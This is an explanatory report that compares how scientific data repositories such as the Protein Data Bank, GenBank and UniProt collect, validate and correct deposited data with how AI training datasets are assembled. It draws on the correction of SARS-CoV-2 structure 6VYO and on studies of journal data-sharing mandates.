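# What shared AI training datasets can learn from scientific data repositories

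## What is a scientific data repository, and why compare it with an AI training dataset?

A scientific data repository is an organisation that accepts data from many researchers, keeps them, and distributes them under published rules. One of the best known is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It turned 55 in 2026, and by 1 October of that year it had released 260,724 structures, according to RCSB PDB (2026), the American partner in the international group that runs it. Giving data to a repository is called deposition, and researchers who do it receive an accession number, a permanent identifier that anyone can cite and look up.

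An AI training dataset is the collection of examples that a machine learning model learns from. Like a repository, it pools the work of many people and is used for purposes that most of them never had in mind. Repositories have spent decades working out how to check and correct such material and pay for its upkeep. This report compares the two to find out which repository practices could improve training datasets, and in particular whether they could help make AI systems safer.

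### One record, from deposit to correction

On 27 February 2020, a group led by the structural biologist Andrzej Joachimiak deposited a structure from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The structure, entry 6VYO, shows the part of the nucleocapsid protein that binds the virus's RNA.

wwPDB (2025), the worldwide partnership that runs the archive, requires depositors to supply the coordinates of the molecule's atoms, the sequence and source organism of the sample, a description of the experiment, and the names of the people responsible. Most of this is metadata, the information someone else needs to interpret a record. For a structure determined with X-rays, such as 6VYO, depositors must also supply the measurements the model is based on. Other people can then validate the model by testing it against those measurements, as well as against what chemistry allows.

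The deposition software issues the accession number as soon as the depositor completes the form, so the number shows only that the archive received a submission. The archive's own specialists, called biocurators, then curate the entry: they review it, standardise it and ask the depositors about oddities such as implausible bond lengths. The depositors then get a validation report and have three weeks to respond. If they don't respond and no problem is outstanding, wwPDB treats the entry as approved. Depositors may ask for immediate release or hold the entry back for up to a year, usually until their paper appears. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* reports that 85.6% of 2025 deposits were held for publication.

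Joachimiak's group released its structure, 6VYO, without waiting to publish a paper on it. The RCSB PDB makes new entries public every Wednesday, and 6VYO came out on 11 March 2020, less than two weeks after deposition. The paper describing it appeared only in 2024, according to the entry's public page, *Crystal structure of RNA binding domain of nucleocapsid phosphoprotein*.

The structure was excellent overall, but it contained a mistake. *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures* (Croll, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes how Jane and David Richardson of Duke University examined the model by eye, starting at its zinc-binding sites. Next to each zinc ion they found a second zinc ion, only 2.2 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Two positive ions do not sit that close together, and the crystals had grown in a solution containing zinc chloride, so the second ion was almost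 certainly chloride. Automated validation does not test for this kind of error, which Croll and colleagues compare to a typo that changes the meaning in an important place. The Richardsons emailed Joachimiak on 24 March. He agreed the next day, and on 8 April the archive released version 2.0 under the same accession number.

Anyone who downloads 6VYO now gets the corrected coordinates, and the older versions remain available in a separate archive. The public page lists six versions, with the date and kind of change for each. Repositories use the term "provenance" for a documented origin and history of changes.

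By then other work already depended on the entry. RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of RNA-binding domain of nucleocapsid phosphoprotein from SARS CoV-2* shows that researchers used 6VYO as the starting model for another crystal form of the same protein domain, with measurements taken on 7 April 2020, the day before the correction. Starting from a known structure saves labour, but it can carry its mistakes into the new one. In a different viral protein, Croll and colleagues traced one error, a stretch of sequence shifted by nine positions, from structures released in 2019 to at least three released in 2020.

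### Archives, knowledgebases and general stores

The PDB is an archive of primary records, meaning that each entry is the depositor's own result. When wwPDB staff tidy up the whole collection, they may change names and metadata but never the coordinates. GenBank, the American archive of DNA and RNA sequences, also holds primary records. It exchanges data with partners in Europe and Japan, and *The INSDC specifications* (Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues, 2026) sets out the minimum checks the three have agreed on. No partner accepts data that fail these checks. Submitters can expect data that pass, and that comply with the database's terms of use, to be accepted.

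A repository can meet the minimum requirements and still hold incorrect records. *How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?* lists at least nine virus genomes with collection dates between 2021 and 2024 that are identical to the reference genome, whose sample dates from December 2019. After four years of spreading, a virus should have picked up about 82 mutations, and the chance that it would have none is below one in 10<sup>35</sup>. These genomes are very unlikely to be what their submitters said they were, but they have accession numbers like any others.

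UniProt is a curated knowledgebase of protein sequences and functions. Its staff draw on the archives and the scientific literature to compile an entry for each protein; the page for 6VYO links to one. UniProt has two tiers (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, *UniProt*, 2024). Experts add and evaluate the information in the reviewed tier, Swiss-Prot, while software annotates the far larger unreviewed tier, TrEMBL.

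A knowledgebase also selects which entries to keep, which an archive mostly avoids. UniProt has been shrinking its knowledgebase to reduce the number of near-identical sequences. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that 125.9 million entries left the knowledgebase during 2025 and another 58.9 million were marked for removal, while 141.2 million were to be kept. The removed sequences remain in UniParc, UniProt's archive, but a routine search no longer finds them. Removing duplicates is reasonable, since they slow searches and clutter the results, but it affects some groups of organisms more than others. Among the entries the paper examines, UniProt is keeping 62.5% of those from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, but only 22.6% of those from archaea, a group of microbes that biologists know much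 less well. Anyone who filters a training dataset for quality faces the same choice between reducing clutter and keeping material on less-studied subjects.

General-purpose repositories such as Zenodo and Dryad take data from any field of research. Zenodo gives every upload a permanent identifier, as OpenAIRE explains, and requires little of depositors. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the repositories whose operators see them as infrastructure and do not review data. Zenodo still excludes malicious content and material with no connection to research (*What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*), and it requires every deposit to be based on research by the human authors (*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*).

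Dryad's curators check that every submission's files open and its metadata make sense, according to Dryad's *Dataset curation*. But Dryad's *publication policy* states that Dryad will not check "the scientific validity, veracity, accuracy or completeness" of a dataset. Someone who hears that a dataset has been curated could easily assume that Dryad had checked these too.

### How a model learns, and from what

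A machine learning model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, software shows the model examples and repeatedly makes small changes to those values to bring its output closer to the desired output. Developers usually train large models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model learns general patterns from unlabelled material; a language model does this by predicting the next fragment of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or behaviour, often with the right answers attached. Developers then test the model on a held-out test set, which contains examples kept out of training. If test examples get into the training data, a problem researchers call leakage, the model can score well because it has already seen the answers.

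In protein science, for example, Google Research's ProtNLM model produces a short description of a protein's function from its sequence. Bateman and colleagues report that Google pretrained it on about 30 million unlabelled sequences from a UniProt dataset and fine-tuned it on labelled sequences from Pfam, a database of protein families. UniProt has also run public tests of similar models. In one, it supplied a training set and a test set of a million proteins and invited entrants to predict where proteins bind metals. Every entry produced many false positives, which nobody could have learned from the training data alone.

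Developers of large language models need far more text than any repository holds, and they generally draw it from four kinds of source. Most of it comes from web crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages collected this way. Developers remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The second source is text licensed from publishers and other owners, and the third is public datasets such as encyclopaedias, computer code and collections that researchers have shared. The fourth is text generated by other models, such as worked solutions to problems, and it is especially common in fine-tuning.

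Scientific databases also contain model-generated material. UniProt has used the model ProtNLM to name more than 28 million proteins that its entries had called "uncharacterized". UniProt also offers its data for training, so a later model may learn from an earlier one's guesses unless its developers keep track of where each name came from.

A more basic difference between a crawled page and 6VYO is that nobody deposited the page. Its author didn't fill in a form or agree to answer questions about it. The Richardsons could get a wrong ion fixed in two weeks because the entry listed a person responsible for it.

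### What FAIR data and "verified" data are

The most influential general standard for research data is the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. *Data and AI for science* (Norori, Albornoz and McBride, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, explains them roughly as follows. Findable means that people and machines can find both the data and the metadata. Accessible means that there is a clear route to access, including any authorisation a user needs, so data can be FAIR without being open to everyone. Interoperable means that the data can be combined with other datasets and work with the software researchers use. Reusable means that the data are described fully enough for someone else to replicate the work.

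None of the four principles requires the data to be correct. Norori and colleagues treat accuracy separately, as one aspect of data quality, and define it as how closely the data match what they represent. Anyone could find, download and reuse 6VYO on the day of its release, even though it contained the wrong ions.

Machine learning has a well-known case of its own in the German Credit dataset, which contains customer records from a German bank. A widely used machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine, has offered it since 1994, and researchers use it to test whether a model can tell good credit risks from bad. Longjohn and colleagues report that the documentation gave the wrong codes for eight of the variables. In the housing column, for example, 2 stands for a tenant, but the documentation listed it as the code for an owner. Anyone who relied on this metadata would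 misread the data, even if the numbers in the file were correct. The statistician Ulrike Grömping worked out the right codes from old papers and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty one has remained in wide use.

"Verified" is a looser word than "FAIR", and people use it to mean several different things. It can mean that someone has documented who made the data, how, and what has changed since. It can mean that someone has tested the data against evidence and found them accurate. It can also mean that the people who own the data or appear in them have permitted the intended use. Usage rights are difficult to settle for AI because it is unclear whether a model trained on a dataset counts as a derivative work. Longjohn and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had no licence specified on Hugging Face, a popular sharing site.

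The remaining sense is screening for hazards, which means that someone has looked for harmful content, such as private information, instructions for making weapons, or text planted to corrupt a model. Scientific repositories do some of this. According to Dryad's *The top reason for publication delays* (2023), the curators' duties include confirming that data on human subjects are properly anonymised and that data on species do not put vulnerable populations at risk. A language model's training data would need a broader search.

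In March 2020, the first release of 6VYO could be called "verified" in only two of the four senses. Its origin was known, including the responsible scientist and the experimental measurements, and anyone could access and reuse it because the PDB distributes its data freely to the public. But the structure was inaccurate at an important site. Calling it verified as free of hazards would also have been unsupported, because wwPDB's deposition policies included no test of whether a structure might help someone do harm. A dataset should be called "verified" without qualification only when someone has checked all four by a stated method.

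The comparison with AI datasets is worth taking seriously partly because at least one scientific archive has already been useful for machine learning. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, point out that PDB structures served as training data for AlphaFold 2, the program that predicts protein structures. Errors also spread in both settings because people build on records they have not checked themselves. But there are reasons to doubt the comparison. A protein structure can be tested against measurements and the rules of chemistry, while no comparable test exists for much of what people write on the web. Longjohn and colleagues observe that machine learning repositories hold data from many fields, and so lack the single community of experts that a specialised archive can call on for review. Kesselman and Schuler (2025), in *It's the Data Stupid*,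 see limits in traditional repositories even for science, where research priorities change faster than the software can easily follow. The datasets also differ in size, since the PDB took 55 years to release some 260,000 structures and a single web crawl can run to billions of pages. These doubts apply most to pretraining data from the open web, and less to a small fine-tuning set that named experts have written.

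## How did repositories get scientists to hand over their data?

Most scientists deposit a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) because they cannot publish their paper without an accession number. Few share a structure as early as Joachimiak's group, which released 6VYO years before publishing a paper on it. The PDB operated for 18 years before its field had a written rule on deposition, and another 19 years passed before every new X-ray structure had to be deposited with the measurements behind it.

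### From letters to a condition of publication

Before the Protein Data Bank (PDB), laboratories exchanged structures on punched cards, one card for each atom, so sending a colleague even a small protein such as myoglobin took more than 1,000 cards. Helen Berman, one of the crystallographers who proposed a central archive, describes this practice in *The Protein Data Bank* (2008). The archive opened in 1971, and contributing data was voluntary. It had 13 structures ready to distribute in 1974 and 23 in January 1976.

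At first, the PDB asked scientists for their data. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) reports that Tom Koetzle, who ran the PDB from 1973, wrote to protein crystallographers to tell them it existed. Scientists who had just published a structure got letters and phone calls requesting the coordinates. This was feasible because there were so few research groups that one person could know almost everyone in the field.

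In the 1980s, gene cloning, stronger X-ray sources and faster computers allowed many more groups to solve structures, and other biologists began to want the results. Berman and Burley (2025) write in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that it became clear valuable data would probably be lost without firmer rules. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals to encourage scientists to deposit their data. Fred Richards circulated a petition demanding that journals require this for publication, and almost 200 colleagues signed. Meanwhile, several committees spent years debating exactly what depositors should hand over and when.

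The result was a one-page document from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's international scientific body. Under the *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989), anyone publishing a structure should deposit the atomic coordinates and the structure factors, which are the processed X-ray measurements behind the model. A paper that only traced the path of the protein chain needed coordinates for just one atom per link, but a paper that discussed atomic details needed the full list. Authors could ask the PDB to keep the coordinates private for up to a year after publication, and the structure factors for up to four years.

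To enforce deposition, the policy also required authors to state in the paper that they had deposited the data. The IUCr could only urge other journals to adopt these terms. Most major ones did, according to *The Protein Data Bank*, and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), a US government funder, made its grants conditional on sharing structural data.

Journals did not always insist, however. *Making protein structure coordinates available*, an IUCr letter to the editor, recounts writing to four journals that had published papers without coordinates: *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* responded, and the missing coordinates reached the PDB. *Cell* and *Nature* did not answer. As late as 1998, Wlodawer, Davies and colleagues complained in *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* that the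 policy was "not uniformly enforced".

Most journals eventually began requiring a valid PDB identifier before publishing a structure. This is a much better test than a sentence promising that the data are in the archive, because an editor can look up an identifier in a minute without knowing any crystallography. A valid identifier shows that the archive has received a submission, though not that the structure is right.

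The PDB took longer to get the underlying measurements, which let other people check a model. Although the 1989 policy said that authors should deposit structure factors, Berman and colleagues describe this part as optional, and the PDB kept accepting structures without them. The IUCr made them compulsory for its own journals in 2000, and the wwPDB did so for all X-ray structures in 2008. The wwPDB set similar requirements for the two other main methods as they matured. Since 2010, researchers who use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) have had to deposit chemical shifts, the signals that reveal the surroundings of individual atoms. Since 2016, those who use electron microscopy have had to deposit the three-dimensional map into which they fitted their atoms.

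Compliance with the X-ray rule is close to complete. Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013) report in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted to the PDB in 2011–2013 came with both a model and experimental data. The figure excludes structures that never reached the PDB, so it measures how well the archive's own rule works but not how many authors avoided the archive.

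### Daily release of the human genome

The PDB's rules let scientists keep their data until they published. The leaders of the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, wanted data much sooner. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put raw sequence online immediately and would not seek patents on it. These terms became known as the Bermuda Principles. By early 1998 the project had formal policies requiring daily release, whereas the American funders' 1992 policy had allowed six months.

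The practice of sharing data before publication came from research on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). Biologists studying the worm had long shared data well before publication so that laboratories working on the same genome could coordinate their work and catch one another's errors. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed doing the same for human DNA. Supporters also hoped that early release would keep gene patents from hindering research.

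Some of the project's own scientists and administrators worried that laboratories would release poor data too early, and that journals might object to results already public. Several governments also wanted publicly funded research to produce patents. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release, and their laboratories needed exceptions.

They agreed largely because of pressure from funders. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the project's human sequencing. Michael Morgan, who helped manage the project for the Wellcome Trust, recalls that laboratories had to accept the principles if they wanted to stay in the sequencing "club" (Morgan (2011), in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*). A group that refused would have lost its place long before it had a paper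 to publish. The funders had no such leverage over groups outside the club, such as Celera, a company that sequenced the genome separately and sought patents on a number of genes, although it eventually deposited its sequence in GenBank.

NIGMS later used its funding in a similar way for protein structures. It paid for the Protein Structure Initiative, whose centres solved structures in large numbers. Under NIGMS's *Policy on Release of Structures*, the centres had to deposit each structure within four weeks of completing it and make it public immediately.

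### Why a gate works

Journals and funders can both set up a gate, a point that a scientist cannot pass without depositing data. Some simple arithmetic shows why this works better than a request. A researcher who cares only about saving time will deposit if

*chance of being stopped × loss from being stopped > cost of depositing.*

Suppose preparing and depositing a dataset takes three days, and a researcher whose paper is stopped for missing data loses 60 days. If the journal requires deposit but nobody checks, the chance of being stopped might be 2%. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 days, which is less than the three days of work, so the researcher doesn't deposit. If someone checks every manuscript on submission and catches 95% of the missing datasets, the expected loss rises to 57 days, and the researcher deposits. Depositing saves time on average once the chance of being stopped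 is above 5%.

A journal that checks reliably can also use mild penalties. Suppose an editor returns the manuscript with a request for the data, which delays the author by five days. With a 95% chance of being stopped, an author who hasn't deposited the data can expect to lose 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 days, still more than depositing takes. Without regular checks, the chance of being stopped is 2%, so the penalty would have to exceed 150 days to have the same effect.

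These numbers are invented, and real researchers also share data out of habit or conviction. But the arithmetic suggests that authors will supply whatever the gatekeeper checks for. If an editor checks only for a sentence about data, authors have a reason to write that sentence but little reason to do more.

A legal duty to report works the same way. American law gives the sponsors of many clinical trials a year after completion to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. By then the trial is over and the sponsor may not be waiting for anyone's permission, so the pressure to report on time depends on whether officials look for late results and penalise them. *Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals* (Alsheikh-Ali, Qureshi and colleagues, 2011) also points out that the legislation on trial results did not require sponsors to release the raw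 data.

A gatekeeper also needs something to withhold. Journals and funders can withhold the publications and grants that scientists depend on, but a company can release an AI model without a journal's approval.

### How well authors comply

Outside structural biology, scientists often don't follow journals' data rules. Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues examined the first ten research papers of 2009 in each of 50 high-impact journals. Some kind of data policy applied to 351 of the 500 papers, and 208 of those papers (59%) did not fully comply. The policies still seemed to matter, since all 47 papers with their full raw data online were subject to one.

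*How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* (Hamilton, Page and colleagues, 2022) later compared data sharing under different journal policies, using a random sample of 306 cancer papers from 2019. Of the 29 papers in journals that required all authors to share data, 14 (48%) did so. The odds of sharing were 9.5 times as high as in journals with no policy (95% confidence interval 3.26 to 30.85). Because odds are the ratio of papers that shared data to papers that did not, this corresponds to sharing rates of 48% under a mandate and roughly 9% without a policy. Encouragement alone had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.1 (0.41 to 3.14).

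Both studies are observational. Nobody randomly assigned mandates to journals, and authors choose where to submit their work. A mandate is easier to introduce in a field where people already share data, and may then seem to have caused sharing that began before it.

*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the largest review of the evidence, suggests that habit matters. It combined 105 studies covering more than 2.1 million medical and health articles. The review estimated that 8% of articles published between 2016 and 2021 declared their data public, and that only 2% had actually made their data public. The table gives its estimates of actual sharing under different journal policies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

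| Journal policy | All types of data | Sequence data |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4% (0–95%) | 46% (0–100%) |
| Encourages sharing | 8% (0–48%) | 57% (15–94%) |
| Requires sharing | 33% (5–69%) | 67% (45–86%) |

Each estimate comes from only two or three studies, so the intervals are wide. Researchers who work with sequences seem to share them about half the time even without a rule, perhaps because they have had GenBank and its partners for decades and rely on other people's deposits. A journal that copies the rule in a field without such an archive or custom should expect less sharing.

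Only eight of the review's 105 studies had a low risk of bias. None examined whether authors obey the rules of funders or institutions, so the review doesn't cover the kind of pressure that the Human Genome Project used. It does give a reason to avoid the common compromise of promising to share data on request. In journals that required authors to share on request, people who asked for the data got them only about 21% of the time.

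### Authors supply what journals check

In March 2014 the publisher PLOS began requiring every paper to include a statement about where readers could find the data. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,593 of these statements from the journal. By 2016 only 0.7% of papers lacked one. PLOS also strongly recommended putting the data in a repository, but only 18.2% of the statements named a repository or other specific source.

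Most of the rest said that the data were in the paper or its supplementary files, and 15,128 papers used exactly the same sentence to say so. Papers often contain only summaries, which are of little use for repeating the analysis. A few authors had evidently not finished the form, and one published statement still had "XXX" in place of the database name and accession numbers.

The study of cancer papers found a similar gap. When journals required a data statement, 88% of papers included one, but when journals required data sharing, 48% of papers shared data. Of the 59 papers that declared their data public, 49 had data that were accessible, but only one met all the criteria Hamilton and colleagues used to test whether data were FAIR. The most common fault was the lack of a permanent identifier, which structural biology journals ask for.

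If authors respond to checks, a journal that starts checking for data should receive more of it. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From policy to practice*, using records from *Ecology Letters*. In the summer of 2021, the journal asked only for a statement, which could promise a link to the data after acceptance. Of 201 submissions, 134 (67%) complied. In 2023 the journal began requiring a working link to data and code at submission, and from August that year the managing editor checked every manuscript. That autumn, 124 of 291 first submissions (43%) had a working link.

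Compliance fell because the new rule required more, but the share of authors who provided a link rose. The paper does not state how many did so in 2021, but its chi-squared statistic corresponds to 34 of the 201, or about 17%, so the share rose about two and a half times. The later figure also describes what authors did before the editor could send anything back.

This is better evidence than a comparison between different journals, but it is still observational. There was no similar journal without a new rule to compare it with, and data sharing was becoming more common anyway. The 2021 figures also leave out 79 manuscripts that the journal rejected before review, while the 2023 figures include all submissions. Nobody checked whether the links led to complete data.

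*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has required data at submission since about 2017, and its staff return manuscripts that lack them. Of 2,000 research submissions with data in the year to February 2024, 96.5% included a link or supplementary files. That figure excludes manuscripts that staff had sent back and not yet received again, so it doesn't measure how willing authors are to share their data.

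Few journals in the field go this far. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues reviewed the policies of 275 journals that publish ecology and evolution research, and found that 38.2% required authors to share data, but only 22.6% required it in time for peer review. The second figure may be too high, because it assumes that one large publisher, whose timing was unclear, requires data by then. Without that assumption, the share would be 11.2%.

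### What depositors stood to lose

Scientists can lose much more than a few days' work by depositing their data. They also worry about being scooped, when someone else uses their data to publish a finding first. In the 1980s a protein structure often took years to solve and many more months to analyse. The 1989 policy also mentions a concern that early results would be inaccurate in detail, and states that researchers should have the chance to finish interpreting them.

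This fear makes researchers less willing to deposit their data. If there is a 10% chance that a rival will publish first, and this would be as bad as losing 100 days of work, the expected loss from depositing rises from three days to 13. The journal must then have a 22% chance of catching an offender, instead of 5%, for complying to be worthwhile. An embargo, a fixed period during which the archive holds the data but does not release them, removes most of this extra loss. Because the archive already has the data, they are safe even if the researcher later loses interest or changes jobs.

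When depositors can delay the release of their data, other scientists have to wait for it. In 1998, when the PDB was receiving a new structure every five hours on average, nearly half of the entries were not available immediately. Wlodawer and colleagues argued that the one-year hold was no longer needed, because researchers could often solve a structure in less than a year. They wanted the PDB to release coordinates no later than the day of publication and to hold measurements for at most one year instead of four. They also noted that long holds had never been allowed in gene sequencing.

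The IUCr then changed its rules. Its *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* (2000) still acknowledged a strong feeling that some delay after publication could be justified in exceptional circumstances. Depositors can still embargo their data before publication, and most do.

Scientists also get little credit for the work of depositing data. The usual remedy is data citation, in which people who use a dataset cite its source as they would cite a paper. Under the 1989 policy, users were to cite both the original publication and the PDB. The Human Genome Project had a harder problem, because its laboratories released data before they had published anything citable. Between 1998 and 2003, the project revised its principles several times to explain how others could use the sequences while being fair to their producers, who often planned papers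 of their own.

It is unclear how much credit scientists get for sharing data. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues cite several studies in which papers with shared data received more citations. In the cancer sample, the odds of having shared data were 4.3 times as high for the most-cited quarter of papers as for the least-cited quarter. But the difference was no longer statistically significant after Hamilton and colleagues took the journals' policies into account. Prestigious journals may have both stricter sharing rules and more readers, which could explain the original difference.

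Federer and colleagues mention two surveys in which about a quarter of respondents said they would avoid journals with data-sharing policies. A journal that is alone in setting a strict rule therefore risks losing papers to its competitors. Crystallographers have little to gain by switching journals, because virtually every journal that publishes protein structures has the same data-sharing requirement.

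People have proposed many other rewards, such as badges on papers, grants that cover archiving costs, and credit for shared data in hiring and promotion. There is little evidence on whether they work. The review by Hamilton and colleagues found that researchers in medicine have published more opinion pieces about the lack of incentives than experiments testing incentives. It also found that the effects of embargoes and some other measures remain unclear.

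## How is a deposit checked before others rely on it?

A PDB identifier does not guarantee that a structure is sound, so users depend on the archive's checks. Young, Westbrook and colleagues (2018) report in *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access* that the archive received 11,641 structures in 2016 and had about 17 biocurators to review them. That is nearly 700 structures per person per year, or about three every working day. Software therefore has to do the routine checking, leaving biocurators free for questions that need a specialist.

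### From upload to release

Depositors upload their files to OneDep, a system that all the archive's regional centres share. The software first checks that the required items are present and in the right format. About 600 items, such as the instrument used, have a fixed list of permitted answers. Many numerical items have a likely range, such as 0.01 to 0.2 for one measure of how well repeated X-ray readings agree. If a depositor enters 13 for that measure, the software flags the value for a second look, because the true value is probably 0.13.

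OneDep then produces a preliminary validation report. Depositors must download it and either accept it or upload better data before they can submit. They can also run the same checks on a public server while they are still building the model.

After submission, a biocurator checks the entry in a set order. An early step is identifying the ligands, which are small molecules bound to the protein. About three quarters of PDB structures contain at least one, not counting water, and it may be the drug the study is about. Software searches a dictionary of known molecules for the closest match, and the biocurator compares the two and decides whether they are the same molecule. If nothing matches, the biocurator writes a new definition, which becomes the reference for every later deposit containing that molecule.

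The biocurator next compares three versions of the protein's sequence: the one the depositor reported for the sample, the one implied by the atoms in the model, and the one in UniProt. A difference could be a deliberate mutation, a leftover from purifying the protein, or a mistake in the model, and often only the depositor knows which.

At the end, the biocurator sends the depositor a letter listing the main problems, along with the curated files and the official validation report. Young and colleagues found that 26% of the issues in these letters were groups of atoms with the wrong handedness, 24% were faulty links in the molecular chain, 12% were atoms too close together, and 8% were sequence mismatches. Depositors replaced their coordinates or measurements in 29% of the deposits made in 2015 and 25% of those made in 2016. Some did so because a journal's reviewers, rather than the archive's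 staff, had found a problem.

The official report is confidential at first, but depositors can submit it to a journal with their manuscript. *Structure*, *eLife* and the *Nature* journals are among those that require it. The archive publishes the report when it releases the structure. Most readers at that point are not specialists, since Young and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of PDB users have little or no expertise in structural biology.

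### Three checks and a percentile

*Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of the model alone, the measurements alone, and the fit between them. Three of the main scores for a protein structure solved with X-rays work as follows.

A protein's backbone is a chain of units called residues, and it can twist at two bonds in each residue. Most combinations of the two twist angles are rare because they would make atoms collide. Validation software compares each residue's angles with those in a reference set of high-quality structures. It then reports the percentage of residues with very unusual angles, which are called Ramachandran outliers.

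Two unbonded atoms can't come closer than a certain distance. A pair that is closer than that in a model is called a clash, and the clashscore is the number of clashes per 1,000 atoms. A model with 4,000 atoms and 20 clashes therefore has a clashscore of 5.

*The free R-factor.* An X-ray experiment yields thousands of measured values, and a model of the atoms predicts what each should be. The R-factor is the total disagreement divided by the total of the measured values:

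*R* = Σ |measured − predicted| ÷ Σ measured

If three measurements are 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 90, 65 and 45, then *R* is (10 + 5 + 5) ÷ 200, or 0.10. A lower *R* means a closer fit, but researchers adjust the model to make *R* low, and with enough adjustment they can fit the noise as well as the molecule. So they set aside 5–10% of the measurements and never use them for fitting. The free R-factor is *R* calculated on those measurements alone. If it is much higher than the ordinary *R*, the model probably fits the other measurements too closely. A held-out test set serves the same purpose in machine learning, and it fails in the same way if the held-out data are used for fitting.

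A summary near the start of the report gives these scores as percentiles. One percentile ranks the structure against the whole archive, and another ranks it against X-ray structures of similar resolution (the fineness of detail in the measurements). If a model has a better clashscore than 40% of the archive but a better one than 85% of structures at similar resolution, its makers have done well with limited data, which is what a journal reviewer wants to know. Someone who needs precise atomic positions should probably look for another structure.

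A percentile ranks a structure against others but can't show that it is right. A structure can score well on average and still contain local errors, such as the wrong ions in 6VYO. Its percentile can also change when the structure hasn't, because the archive recalculates the ranks every year, and Gore and colleagues expect older entries to slip as newer ones improve. An outlier isn't always a mistake. One residue in the protein annexin always fails the backbone test, but it helps to hold a calcium ion, and its odd shape appears to be real. A depositor who changed it to improve the score would make the model worse.

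### Who sets the standard

Starting in 2008, the wwPDB set up a task force of outside experts for each experimental method to help choose these tests. As Berman and Burley describe, the experts tried out validation procedures on reference data and recommended which ones to adopt. In 2017 the reports included tests of how well X-ray models fitted their measurements, but the criteria for NMR and electron microscopy were still in development.

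Software can run such tests only if every file records the same information in the same way. From 1976 the PDB used a format based on punched cards, with 80 characters to a line. The fixed columns limited how many atoms and chains a file could hold, so the archive had to split very large structures across several entries. In the 1990s an IUCr working group developed a replacement, now called PDBx/mmCIF, which became the archive's master format in 2014.

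The new format is based on a data dictionary, which defines each item, the values it may take and how it relates to other items. By October 2017, the dictionary had almost 7,000 items. For instance, when researchers produce a mouse protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, one item records the mouse as the source and another records *E. coli* as the host. A program searching for mouse proteins can then find the entry without misclassifying it as bacterial.

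NMR deposits show how slowly a standard can spread. Researchers build NMR models from restraints, which are limits on the distances and angles between atoms, inferred from measurements. Different programs write restraints in different formats, which made them hard to check automatically. By January 2017 the field had a shared exchange format and a dictionary that could handle it. The wwPDB has distributed NMR data in standard formats since 2020, but it continued to accept the old formats from depositors. *Biological Magnetic Resonance Data Bank*, a paper on the partnership's NMR archive, gave the end of 2023 as a tentative date for phasing them out.

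That date passed, and the new one is February 2027, according to RCSB PDB's *Harmonization of NMR Data Deposition* (2026). From then on, OneDep will accept NMR measurements only as a single combined file in one of two standard formats, and the model only in PDBx/mmCIF. Depositors whose software can't yet produce these files can use a free converter, which reads 12 formats for restraints alone. The shared format will become compulsory ten years after it became available, even though the field already had a central archive and a deposition mandate.

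### Have the checks improved the data?

X-ray structures have improved on the measures emphasised in the wwPDB's validation reports. Of those deposited in 2016 and since released, only 25, or 0.2%, had more than 5% of their residues flagged as backbone outliers. But the reports did not start this improvement, which Gore and colleagues date to about 2005, because depositors first received them in August 2013. Better software for building models must account for some of it, and the 2008 rule that made depositing X-ray measurements compulsory may also have contributed. Before that rule, crystallographers with worse free R-factors were less likely to deposit their measurements, which made the models that most needed checking harder to check.

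In other parts of the archive, the geometry of NMR models and of ligands showed no visible change between 2006 and 2016. Gore and colleagues had only about three years of data from after the reports began, which is a short time for an effect to appear. Still, the figures suggest that publishing a score is not enough to raise it.

### Depth or coverage

The PDB can have a person look at every entry because structures are expensive to determine, and archiving a new one costs less than 1% of that amount. Protein sequences arrive in bulk from genome projects, and UniProt can't review them all. In January 2026 its reviewed tier, Swiss-Prot, held 574,627 of the knowledgebase's 203,130,941 entries, or 0.28%, according to UniProt (2026). Software had annotated the rest. If UniProt cuts the total to about 141 million, as planned, the reviewed share will rise to roughly 0.4% even if its reviewers add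 no entries.

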